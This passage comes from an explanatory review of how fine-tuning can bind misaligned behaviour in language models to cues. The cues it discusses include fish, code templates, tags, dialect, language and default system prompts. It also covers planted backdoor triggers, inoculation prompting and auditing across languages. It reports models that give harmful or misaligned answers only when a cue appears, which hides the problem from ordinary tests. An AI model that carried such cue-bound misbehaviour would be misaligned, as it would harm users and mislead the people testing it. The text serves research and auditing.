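| Being bored on a road trip, or on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making a quick buck, in general or in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner, or for a seafood dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

With 100 answers per question, the lowest of these rates represents very few answers. The model also matched the original GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so neither that test nor the ordinary questions would have revealed a problem.

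The safe recipes served as contrast data, but no training example showed a safe fish dish, so nothing in the data trained the model against linking fish in general with harm.

GPT-4.1's misalignment was only partly conditional on the cue. In the detailed results, it gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes, although Dubiński and colleagues summarise these questions as producing no misaligned answers at any mixture.

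*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B and found that cooking was also a cue. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of plain questions and 17.8% of those with a marine cue. A sentence about cooking raised the rate to 25.3%, although four-fifths of the recipes in training were safe. This may be because the training prompts all ask for recipes, so a sentence about cooking resembles them more closely than one about the sea does.

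### Insecure code diluted with chat

In the mixtures of insecure code and chat described earlier, the formatting cue was a code-style system prompt that asked for the answer inside a Python template. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of code and tested GPT-4.1 as well as GPT-4o.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, code-style prompt | GPT-4.1, code-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
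| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the code-style prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% code. With the prompt, some misalignment appeared even at 5% code. Other reminders of coding also triggered it, including a web application template and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. That note isn't laid out like code, so the cue worked partly through its meaning.

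On a question that offers to grant the model a single wish, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often after training on a mixture with an intermediate share of insecure code. This pattern held across repeated training runs, so an average over eight questions can hide different trends in individual questions.

In a third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples. Its misalignment almost disappeared on plain questions and fell to 0.41% with the code-style prompt, all of it on two of the eight questions. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They emphasise that some misalignment survived, but 0.41% is far below the rates in the mixed models.

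They explain their results by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part and a part that depends on the cue. A simple formula makes this concrete. If $p$ is the probability of a misaligned answer, let

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = u + c\,x$$

where $u$ is the model's overall tendency, $c$ is the effect of the cue, and $x$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The published rates for GPT-4o then give these values.

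| Training | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue | $u$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| 90% code mixed with 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below −5.5 | Above 4.4 |
| Code first, then 10,000 chat examples | About 0.04% | 0.41% | −7.8 | 2.3 |

Mixing in chat data lowered the overall tendency but more than doubled the effect of the cue. Contrast data should have this effect when the good examples never contain the cue. Chat training afterwards seems to have lowered the overall tendency without strengthening the cue's effect, but this estimate is rough because it rests on about ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it. The 65% may also come from a slightly different coding prompt.

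### Prompts that excuse the bad behaviour

A developer can instead change the training prompts so that the bad answers look acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues used an existing dataset in which users explicitly ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when each question was wrapped in a note about preparing class materials. With the same note, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

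Inoculation prompting, the method tested earlier with Spanish and capitals, also tied behaviour to incidental cues. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining* made a similar comparison. Prompts resembling the training prompt raised misalignment only after fine-tuning on risky advice; before that, every test prompt gave the same low rate.

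A prompt can bring a trait back even if it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt used in training. In one dataset, 90 answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 were ordinary. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the same formatting instruction as those 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This largely suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs, but restoring the roleplaying instruction brought the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it revived the persona, so it is hard to predict which prompts will bring a trait back.

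Training a model on its own answers weakened the effect. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the original inoculation prompt was 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% if Qwen3 32B had written them.

Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% after training on answers that included reasoning. Training on those same answers with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so something else about them accounts for most of the improvement.

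### Why general safety examples miss the cue

Mai and Kaczér describe conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a dataset of bad legal advice, legal situations occur only with bad answers. Adding general safety examples, however many, does not remove this correlation, because none involves a legal situation.

To break the correlation, they attached opening sentences from the training prompts to harmless requests and left the good answers unchanged. In one example, a user mentions being overwhelmed by security alerts and then asks for the Instagram account of a film character. The table shows misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B when a sentence about the training subject came before an unrelated question.

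| Safety examples added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with an opening sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with an opening sentence from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

With general safety examples, the models gave misaligned answers to at most 5.6% of questions without the cue, so a test that left out the cue would have made them look much safer than they were.

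Surprisingly, adding opening sentences from everyday chat to the safety examples produced most of the improvement, and sentences from the right subject helped further. The model may have learned to respond to the request and disregard whatever came before it. Repeating the safety examples without an added sentence had no effect, which rules out repetition as the cause.

Many of the answers that remained misaligned were responses to the opening sentence itself. A model that gives bad medical advice when the opening sentence mentions a stomach problem is doing what it was trained to do, and none of these methods stopped it from giving bad answers when a user asked for medical advice.

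The opposite error occurs when a behaviour spreads to a context that only resembles the training data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless answers about farming and animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. The models' rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the problem but did not remove it. General safety data did not reliably help there, but good examples from the affected subject did.

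According to Bakman and colleagues, the original models represented the two kinds of question similarly, so fine-tuning shifted both in the same way. A cue can therefore be broader than the category its designer intended.

### Chunks of training data in released models

Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. For commercial assistants, this stage uses many datasets, each made for a particular purpose and often with its own style. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training, where the chunks are the separate datasets. If one chunk has an unusual format, the format predicts the behaviour taught in that chunk, and the model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to the format.

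Tülu 3, the open model whose training questions about inventions led it to deny true facts, also learned such a link from a mathematics dataset called numinamath. About 23% of the prompts in that dataset contain LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. And 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Suppose numinamath supplied a fifth of all the mathematics prompts. The chance that a mathematics prompt with LaTeX came from it would be

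$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.23}{0.2 \times 0.23 + 0.8 \times 0.0007} \approx 0.99$$

LaTeX in a prompt would then be an almost perfect sign that the prompt belonged to the dataset where answers often use sympy. Tülu 3 cannot run sympy, so it writes the code and invents the output.

When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong. This behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

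Another set of Tülu 3's training tasks used headings such as "Context:" and asked for answers of a word or two. When the researchers put logic questions into the same style, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had a different training mixture, changed little, so the style probably did not make the questions inherently harder.

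Language can act as a cue in the same way. When asked in English how many planets there are, Tülu 3 named all eight and explained what had happened to Pluto, but when asked in Malay it gave only the number. Murray and colleagues found that answers in Malay and Indonesian were this brief at all three model sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and stayed brief through the later stages of training. They did not train separate models to test the cause in this case, so weaker ability in Malay could also contribute.

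Closed models show similar oddities. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. In another test, it always rejected "Does 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?" The model clearly has the right sum, so the wording must be triggering the denial. Anthropic has not published the training data, so the link to a particular dataset is unproven.

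### Cues present in every example

In the mixtures described so far, the cue distinguishes bad examples from good ones. A model can also tie its behaviour to a cue that appears in every training example, even though that cue doesn't distinguish one example from another.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt asked for an answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every training answer had the tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when test questions included the same instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time when they didn't. Models trained on the same advice without tags gave misaligned answers to plain questions 9.5% to 23.5% of the time, so training with tags had confined almost all of the misalignment to questions that asked for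 them.

Models trained on risky financial advice with tags still gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 16% of questions that lacked the tag instruction, compared with 1% to 3% for models trained on dangerous sports advice. Saxena suggests this is because financial ideas are harder to separate from general knowledge, but three subjects are too few to test that explanation.

Rewording the instruction roughly halved misalignment in one model, from 21.8% to 10% or 11%. Saxena concludes that the models responded to the meaning of the instruction, but every rewording named both tags. The models could have been reacting to the tags, or to having started the answer with the first one. A better test would describe the format without using the tags.

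A cue like this can enter the data without anyone noticing. One researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 harmless chat examples to serve as a well-behaved control. The examples had no system prompt, so Qwen's software gave each one its default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the identifying sentence and 2.1% without it. The original model gave none in either condition.

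Two further training runs produced similar gaps. The evidence is still modest, because almost all of the difference came from 18 questions the researcher had written, and hardly any from Betley and colleagues' eight. The identifying sentence also made more answers incoherent, and the headline rates exclude those answers. Counting every answer narrows the gap to 3.5% against 1.9%.

It is also unclear why training on harmless chat caused any misalignment. Some conversations in the dataset contain earlier replies from an older, less careful model, and Qwen may have learned bad habits from them. Alternatively, the extra training may have undone some of Qwen's original safety training. Either way, a test described as having no system prompt may in fact include the system prompt most closely tied to the training data.

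### Dialect

Another small experiment tested whether misalignment depends on the dialect of the question. The researcher wrote questions in Standard American English and used a language model to convert them into African American Vernacular English. The original Qwen2.5 14B scored almost the same on both versions.

Other researchers had trained a version of the model on bad medical advice written in Standard American English. It behaved better on most questions in African American Vernacular English than in Standard American English, but not on a few, including one about ruling the world and one about a husband. This suggests that the misalignment was partly tied to the dialect of the training data, even though that data had no contrast examples.

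The researcher then trained a new model on about 7,000 medical questions. Half were in African American Vernacular English with bad answers, and half were in Standard American English with good answers. The new model scored lower on every question in African American Vernacular English than on its standard counterpart, but it still gave misaligned answers to some standard questions.

All the answers in this dataset were in Standard American English, so only the dialect of the questions could act as a cue. In most multilingual datasets, the language of the answers can also act as one.

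The test was very small, with one model family, a short list of questions and ten answers to each version. The researcher reported average scores without any measure of statistical uncertainty, and did not report having speakers of the dialect check the converted questions. An exaggerated or unnatural conversion might affect a model differently from real speech. The first result in particular could be partly chance. The second is more convincing because the difference went in the same direction on every question and the training data provides a clear explanation for it.

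### Response length

Answer length can mislead experimenters even when they are not studying it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, it largely explained the model's rapid recovery from misalignment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky training did not bring it back until the researchers matched the lengths of the answers.

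The safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, so length was a cue for whether a training answer was good or bad. It is less certain how this cue affected the model. If the model had tied bad advice to short answers, its longer answers to open-ended questions would look safe even though the bad behaviour remained. Comparing misalignment in short and long answers from the same model would test this, but *An Emergent Mirage* does not report such a comparison. Each safe example may also have had more influence on the weights simply because it contained more tokens. The main results come from a single model and one financial dataset, although the researchers saw similar trends with medical advice.

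### Cues of meaning, form and variety

These experiments involve three kinds of cue, which differ in what a tester has to change to remove them.

| Kind of cue | Examples | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fish, a legal problem, cooking | Change the situation that the prompt describes |
| Form | A Python template, LaTeX, tags, answer length | Change the layout and keep the content |
| Variety | Dialect | Say the same thing in another variety |

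Language is the same kind of cue as dialect, since a translation keeps the request and can keep the layout. Tülu 3's short answers in Malay are the closest match among these cases. But changing the language of a request usually changes the language of the answer too. It also replaces nearly every word, and often the script, whereas two dialects of English share most of their vocabulary.

Language and dialect both carry some meaning. A dialect suggests something about who is writing, and a language suggests where the writer lives and which laws or customs apply. A model may respond to those associations instead of the words themselves. Similarly, in the coding experiments, a remark about the user's profession triggered the behaviour even without any code in the prompt.

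If GPT-4o tied poison to the idea of fish, a Spanish question about a fishing trip should also bring out misaligned answers, provided the model represents fishing similarly in both languages. If it tied poison to particular English words, the Spanish question should get a safe answer. Dubiński and colleagues tested only English.

Contrast data alone cannot explain when a language variety becomes a cue. Two studies fine-tuned models on data without any good examples and got different results. Saxena's models were misaligned almost only when the prompt contained a pair of tags, whereas 100 harmful examples in English made Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests in every language that Poppi and colleagues tested.

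## What decides whether a behaviour stays with its training language

Almost any two of the experiments described so far differ in more than one way, such as the model, trait, amount of data or test used, so comparing them can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it. It can still rule out explanations that are too simple.

| Study | Trait | Training language or cue | Contrast data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
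| Poppi and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | English | None | Appeared in every language tested |
| *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* | Emergent misalignment | English | None | Appeared in all eight languages, but unevenly |
| Hawkins and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B | Compliance after harmless training | Portuguese | None | Rose steeply in Portuguese and English |
| Hawkins and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Compliance after harmless training | Portuguese and other languages | None | Rose sharply in the training language, generally fell in English |
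| *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, GLM-Z1 | Refusal of political questions | Chinese | Unknown | Refusals in Chinese, factual answers in English |
| Tan and colleagues | Writing in capitals | Spanish answers, with a system prompt requesting Spanish | None | Capitals often appeared in English answers |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Misalignment from insecure code | Code layout | Ordinary chat | Below 0.4% on plain questions, 25% with a code template |
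| Dubiński and colleagues | Misalignment from poisoned recipes | Fish | Safe recipes without fish | 0% on three plain questions, 1% to 9% on their sea versions |
| Saxena | Misalignment from bad medical advice | A pair of tags | None | At most 1% without the tags, 12% to 23% with them |
| Dialect experiment | Misalignment from bad medical advice | African American Vernacular English | Good answers to Standard American English | Worse in the training dialect, with some misalignment in the other |

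Saxena's models and Gemma 3 4B developed bound traits without contrast data, so contrast data can't be the whole explanation. The training language can't be either, because the same Portuguese examples raised compliance in both languages in one Gemma model but left a large gap between the two languages in another.

Four factors might explain more of the pattern: contrast data, the overlap between representations, whether training removes a safeguard or adds a behaviour, and how constant the cue is. Researchers have tested contrast data and cue constancy directly, varying each while keeping most of the experiment the same, but mostly with cues other than language. The evidence on overlap is mainly correlational. The idea that losing a safeguard spreads further than gaining a behaviour is an inference from different studies.

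### A linear illustration

An invented example with a linear model shows how contrast data and overlap could interact. Represent a prompt in language $L$ as

$$x_L = s + m_L$$

where $s$ is a part that all languages share and $m_L$ is a mark specific to the language. The shared part has squared length 4 and each mark has squared length 1. The marks are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The model's tendency to show the trait is $w\cdot x_L$, and training finds the smallest weights $w$ that fit the data.

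Suppose the data require a tendency of 1 in Spanish and nothing else. The smallest weights point along the Spanish prompt:

$$w = \frac{x_{\text{Sp}}}{5}, \qquad w\cdot x_{\text{Sp}} = \frac{4+1}{5} = 1, \qquad w\cdot x_{\text{En}} = w\cdot x_{\text{Fr}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

English and French get most of the trait although the data contain neither. Now add contrast data that require 0 in English. The smallest weights have the form $w = a\,x_{\text{Sp}} + b\,x_{\text{En}}$, with

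$$5a + 4b = 1, \qquad 4a + 5b = 0$$

so $a = 5/9$ and $b = -4/9$. Spanish stays at 1 and English falls to 0. French, which the data still don't mention, gets

$$4a + 4b = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

The weights are $\frac{1}{9}s + \frac{5}{9}m_{\text{Sp}} - \frac{4}{9}m_{\text{En}}$. The model now relies less on the shared part and more on the marks, and French has neither the Spanish mark nor the English one.

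With English and French both held at 0, the weights become $\frac{9}{13}x_{\text{Sp}} - \frac{4}{13}x_{\text{En}} - \frac{4}{13}x_{\text{Fr}}$. Another untrained language, say Hindi, gets

$$4\left(\frac{9}{13} - \frac{4}{13} - \frac{4}{13}\right) = \frac{4}{13} \approx 0.31$$

With $k$ contrast languages, the figure is $4/(4k+5)$, which drops below 0.1 only when $k$ reaches nine. In this example, good answers in English completely prevent the behaviour in English but only partly prevent it in every other language.

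This highly simplified illustration gives every language the same shared part, but a prompt in a low-resource language may contain less of it. If a Yoruba prompt contained only half of $s$, Spanish training would give it a tendency of 0.4 instead of 0.8. These tendencies are also not rates of behaviour. A tendency of 0.44 could produce frequent bad answers or almost none, depending on how sharply the model's answers change as the tendency rises.

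A linear model also can only add the effects of the shared part and the mark. A language model can learn a rule that applies only when both are present, so it can confine a trait more tightly to its training language. The language model also starts from existing behaviour rather than from zero, and its training does not necessarily find the smallest change. The example leaves out the language of the answer, which in most multilingual datasets changes with the language of the prompt.

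### What contrast data do

The clearest direct test comes from fine-tuning on mixtures of insecure code and chat. Replacing a tenth of the code with chat almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment on plain questions but left it high with the code template. Having a tenth less bad data could not plausibly explain that drop by itself. Dubiński and colleagues also found this effect of mixing in DeepSeek-V3.1, with both insecure code and bad security advice.

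Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure coding answers, whose prompts contained a special string, and 6,000 secure answers, whose prompts did not. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones when it was absent.

The choice of good examples also matters. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared four safeguards that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its model. Mixing in general examples, selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them, worked best overall. The researchers judged the safeguards on broad misalignment, the narrow task, harmless tasks and coherence. These criteria don't cover misalignment that returns with a cue, and Mai and Kaczér found that general safety examples often left such misalignment in place.

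No experiment in the table trains a model on bad answers in one natural language and good answers in a second, then tests it in a third. The illustration predicts partial transfer to the third language. The poisoned-recipe experiment suggests that transfer could be smaller, because GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of its three test questions, even though no training example resembled them. But when Mai and Kaczér repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, some answers to plain questions were misaligned too, so a developer can't count on the misalignment staying out of plain questions.

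### General and narrow solutions

When the data don't limit a behaviour to a narrow context, training often produces the general version. Soligo et al. argue that this happens because the general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

They first observe that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. This alone would not show that models prefer the general solution, because it might be the only one. But by penalising changes to the model's predictions, they also obtained a narrow solution that ordinary training does not usually reach. They take the general solution's lower loss and greater resistance to disturbance as evidence that it is more efficient and more stable.

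The linear illustration shows a similar efficiency. The weights $w = m_{\text{Sp}}$ are a perfectly narrow solution, giving exactly 1 in Spanish and 0 in every other language. Their squared length is 1, while the weights that spread the trait to every language have a squared length of $1/5$. A training procedure that favours small changes will therefore produce the general weights unless the data rule them out.

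Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for narrower solutions without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule fitted the advice equally well while causing meaningfully less misalignment elsewhere. In most of their other runs, a lower loss on the training data went with more misalignment. These results agree with Soligo et al., but the search covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to look for a different solution.

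*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a reply from August 2026, disputes that different datasets all produce the same general emergent misalignment. The researchers took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. They measured how far the original model's internal state on each prompt was from its average state on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

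They then changed the format of the training data but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice. These changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They concluded that emergent misalignment depends on the data and its format, both because of this result and because misalignment directions from advice and code data have little in common. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

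The distance result is less precise than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. The researchers averaged harm over groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between single prompts. They also reported the result from the best layer for each setting, although the pattern held across many layers. In the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset showed no link between closeness and open-endedness, so open-endedness can't explain the result there.

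Their test with paraphrases is the most relevant to language, because a paraphrase, like a translation, changes the words and keeps the meaning. Distance from the training data barely predicted which paraphrases drew more harmful answers, with correlations of −0.23, −0.03 and 0.07 in three models. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' harm scores predicted this somewhat better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42. Distance may therefore be a good guide to which subjects a trait will reach but a poor guide to which translations of a question, though the researchers did not test translations.

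The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A general solution can be the easiest one to learn and still have a stronger effect on prompts that resemble the training data, which would fit the uneven spread of misalignment in Tiny Aya. The papers do conflict on whether one direction can represent misalignment regardless of the training data, and the reply has better evidence on that point. Soligo et al. are more convincing on why models seldom learn only the narrow task.

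### Overlap between representations

Other measures of similarity inside the model also predict where a trait will appear. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* used Qwen models trained on bad advice under a system prompt about being a malicious assistant. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The researchers tried many other system prompts and compared the model's internal state under each one with its average state during training.

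| Trait and model | Correlation with similarity of internal state | Correlation with similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A trait that depends on late layers need not stay with its training language. The most predictive layers for writing in capitals were close to the output, yet capitals learned from Spanish answers carried over to English in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. For misalignment, the most predictive layers were some way before the end of the model. Misalignment might therefore cross between languages more easily than a writing habit does, since languages share most in the middle layers.

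*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested whether giving models examples of a task in one language helped them do it in another. The examples were in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. Similarity between the models' internal representations of the two languages was a much better predictor of whether the examples helped than linguistic similarity was, though the size of the advantage varied by task and model.

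The results from Poppi and colleagues allow a rough check for fine-tuning. The table covers Qwen2 after harmful training in English. The overlap is the share of important weight changes that each language has in common with English, and the last column is the rise in violations in each language divided by the rise in violations in English.

| Test language | Overlap with English | Rise in violations, relative to English |
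|---|---|---|
| Italian | 90.5% | 87% |
| Chinese | 71.4% | 96% |
| Bengali | 67.7% | 61% |
| Arabic | 61.5% | 77% |

The two languages with more overlap also had the larger rises, but the rise was larger for Chinese than for Italian, and larger for Arabic than for Bengali. Four languages are too few to establish a relationship, and Qwen2 is weaker in Bengali, which may have lowered the Bengali figure.

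Experiments that changed the overlap directly give weaker evidence that it promotes transfer. In mOthello, models with well-aligned languages showed no transfer until the languages also shared an output vocabulary. Veitsman and colleagues realigned XLM-R and saw little difference after ordinary fine-tuning. Low overlap also doesn't reliably confine a behaviour to its training language, as Ivanova's results for refusal in Bashkir showed. Overlap probably makes transfer more likely, but predictions based on a single measurement of it can overestimate or underestimate transfer.

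### Losing a safeguard or gaining a behaviour

Poppi and colleagues removed refusals in one language and the effect spread to all the others, while refusals learned in English alone often fail to protect other languages. Fine-tuning may therefore spread further when it removes a behaviour than when it adds one, and some other results fit this idea.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning three models, which means setting selected weights to zero, to stop them producing harmful answers. Harmful answers became rarer in every model and in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The rates were low to begin with, so the researchers also tested the models with an English instruction designed to defeat refusals. The instruction made the original models much more harmful, and pruning reduced harmful responses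 by more than 99%. Models therefore seem to share some of the machinery for producing harmful answers across languages, as they do for refusing. These results come from pruning rather than fine-tuning, so they don't show what training in a single language would do to those weights.

Several added behaviours also spread across languages. Extraversion learned from English dialogues appeared in Korean and Chinese models, and the habit of answering in English carried over to questions in other languages. In Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, refusals became less common in the training language but generally not in English. This suggests that the removal of a behaviour does not always spread, unless better fluency rather than weaker refusal explains the change.

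Emergent misalignment is also hard to classify because it may be partly a loss of earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared their misaligned models with the pre-trained model, which had no chat or safety training. On 320 questions about harm, the average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.30. This is weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation, and may arise because some questions draw worse answers from any model. The team also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. Even the top-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the worst-rated caused more. Well-rated chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach malice, so damage to earlier training is a plausible cause.

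A more useful distinction may be whether fine-tuning acts on something the original model already uses in several languages. Refusal, writing in capital letters and extraversion could all qualify, whether training strengthens or weakens them. But this distinction too is inferred from separate studies, and it is hard to apply before training because researchers seldom know which parts of the model a dataset will change.

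### How constant the cue is

Every example in a monolingual dataset shares a language, and every example can also share a system prompt. The linear illustration shows why a shared system prompt could matter. If the same system prompt is added to every Spanish example, with a mark of squared length 1 at right angles to the rest, each training prompt has squared length 6. Without the system prompt, Spanish prompts get $5/6$ of the trait and English prompts get $4/6$, so the trait depends partly on the system prompt.

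If the developer uses $n$ different system prompts, each with its own mark, the tendencies without any system prompt are

$$\text{Spanish: } \frac{5n}{5n+1}, \qquad \text{English: } \frac{4n}{5n+1}$$

With ten system prompts, the values are 0.98 for Spanish and 0.78 for English. The trait now barely depends on the system prompt, but it is still four-fifths as strong in English as in Spanish. To make it depend less on Spanish, the developer would have to train in more languages. With five training languages, the value for an untrained sixth would be $20/21$, or about 0.95.

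To test whether it matters that a system prompt stays constant, Riché and Warncke paraphrased fixed system prompts. Paraphrasing sometimes restored wanted traits, but it often weakened the suppression of unwanted ones. Their irrelevant fixed prompts did not suppress writing in Spanish or in capitals.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports a different result for the same two traits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on its own Spanish answers to 4,681 harmless prompts, with the answers converted to capitals. With "You always speak in Spanish" as the training system prompt, the trained model used Spanish in about 1% of its test answers and capitals in 3%. Tan and colleagues had found that models trained with such a prompt often still used capitals. Their training data was mathematics solutions that another model had rewritten, which may explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated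 the cause. Selective learning of Spanish or capitals is evidently less reliable than the original result suggested.

A cue that appears in every training example does not always tie the behaviour to that cue. Tan and colleagues put the same meaningless string in the system prompt of every insecure-code example, and GPT-4.1 was still misaligned when the string was absent. Poppi and colleagues used only English examples, and compliance still spread to other languages. Saxena's tags also appeared in every example, but they confined misalignment almost completely. Perhaps the tags changed the model's internal state more, since they affected both the instruction and the form of the answer. In the illustration, a system prompt mark of squared length 16 would leave Spanish with only $5/21$, or 0.24, when the system prompt was absent. Nobody has measured whether the tags had a larger effect on the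 model's internal state than the meaningless string did.

The closest test that varies language is the refusal training in *Who Transfers Safety?*. Training in several languages helped in Bengali without any Bengali data, while training in English alone gave mixed results. This fits the prediction that training in a variety of languages weakens a behaviour's tie to any one of them, although the researchers tested only one trait and trained only a small set of neurons.

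### Planted triggers in several languages

Security researchers study a deliberate form of binding. They plant a trigger, such as an unusual word, by pairing it with bad behaviour in a small part of the training data. The remaining examples act as contrast data. If this works, the model behaves normally unless the trigger appears. The researchers can then test whether a trigger planted in one language also works in another.

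Studies disagree about how well behaviours transfer between languages. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, found broad transfer in one model and weak transfer in two others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe reports of near-perfect transfer in larger models, but saw none in their own tests of models with one to four billion weights. Model size may therefore matter, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Beniwal and colleagues' three models all had seven or eight billion weights.

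## Auditing a fine-tuned model across languages

A developer who fine-tunes a model in Portuguese and tests it only in English can miss the damage completely, as tests of Gemma 3 4B showed. Auditors can't test every language with every format, so it is more practical to work out which features the model could have tied a behaviour to and test those. The training data is the easiest place to look for these features.

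### Reading the training data

An auditor can start by counting how often a behaviour occurs with each language, format and system prompt. Suppose a company fine-tunes a support assistant on 10,000 conversations, and the behaviour of interest is refusing to help.

| Language | System prompt | Examples | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Various | 6,000 | 4% |
| English | "You are a billing assistant" | 1,000 | 5% |
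| Spanish | "You are a billing assistant" | 3,000 | 38% |
| Spanish | Various | 0 | |

Refusals are about nine times as common in Spanish as in English. The billing prompt makes little difference in English, but it accompanies every Spanish example. The model may therefore have tied refusing to Spanish in general, or only to Spanish with that prompt. To find out which, the auditor needs to try Spanish requests without the prompt. The auditor also needs to test French, because good answers in English only partly prevented the behaviour in a third language in the linear example.

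A feature that occurs in every example is easy to overlook, because there are no examples without it for comparison. The auditor should tabulate the text exactly as the model receives it, including any system prompt that the software adds by default.

Counting also works only for features that somebody thinks to count. Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF that starts from a bad answer and searches the training data for its source. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every training answer. The tool sorts the question descriptions into 25,000 groups. It then finds the 1,000 answer descriptions closest to the bad answer's flaw and counts how often their questions fall into each group.

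The group for formal, elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000 for Tülu 3's tendency to write unrequested code. Tülu 3 also sometimes attributes other companies' models to its own developer, Ai2. The top count for that behaviour was only 212, because 220 of the roughly 940,000 training examples concerned the model's identity. A low count can therefore still point to the right source. The counts show only association, so the auditor has to retrain the model without the suspect examples to confirm the cause.

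### Choosing the test prompts

The next step is to give the original and fine-tuned models the same requests. For the model trained on bad advice in Spanish, a small set of test languages could be as follows.

| Test language | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Spanish | To confirm that the training had an effect |
| English | To compare the results with existing safety tests |
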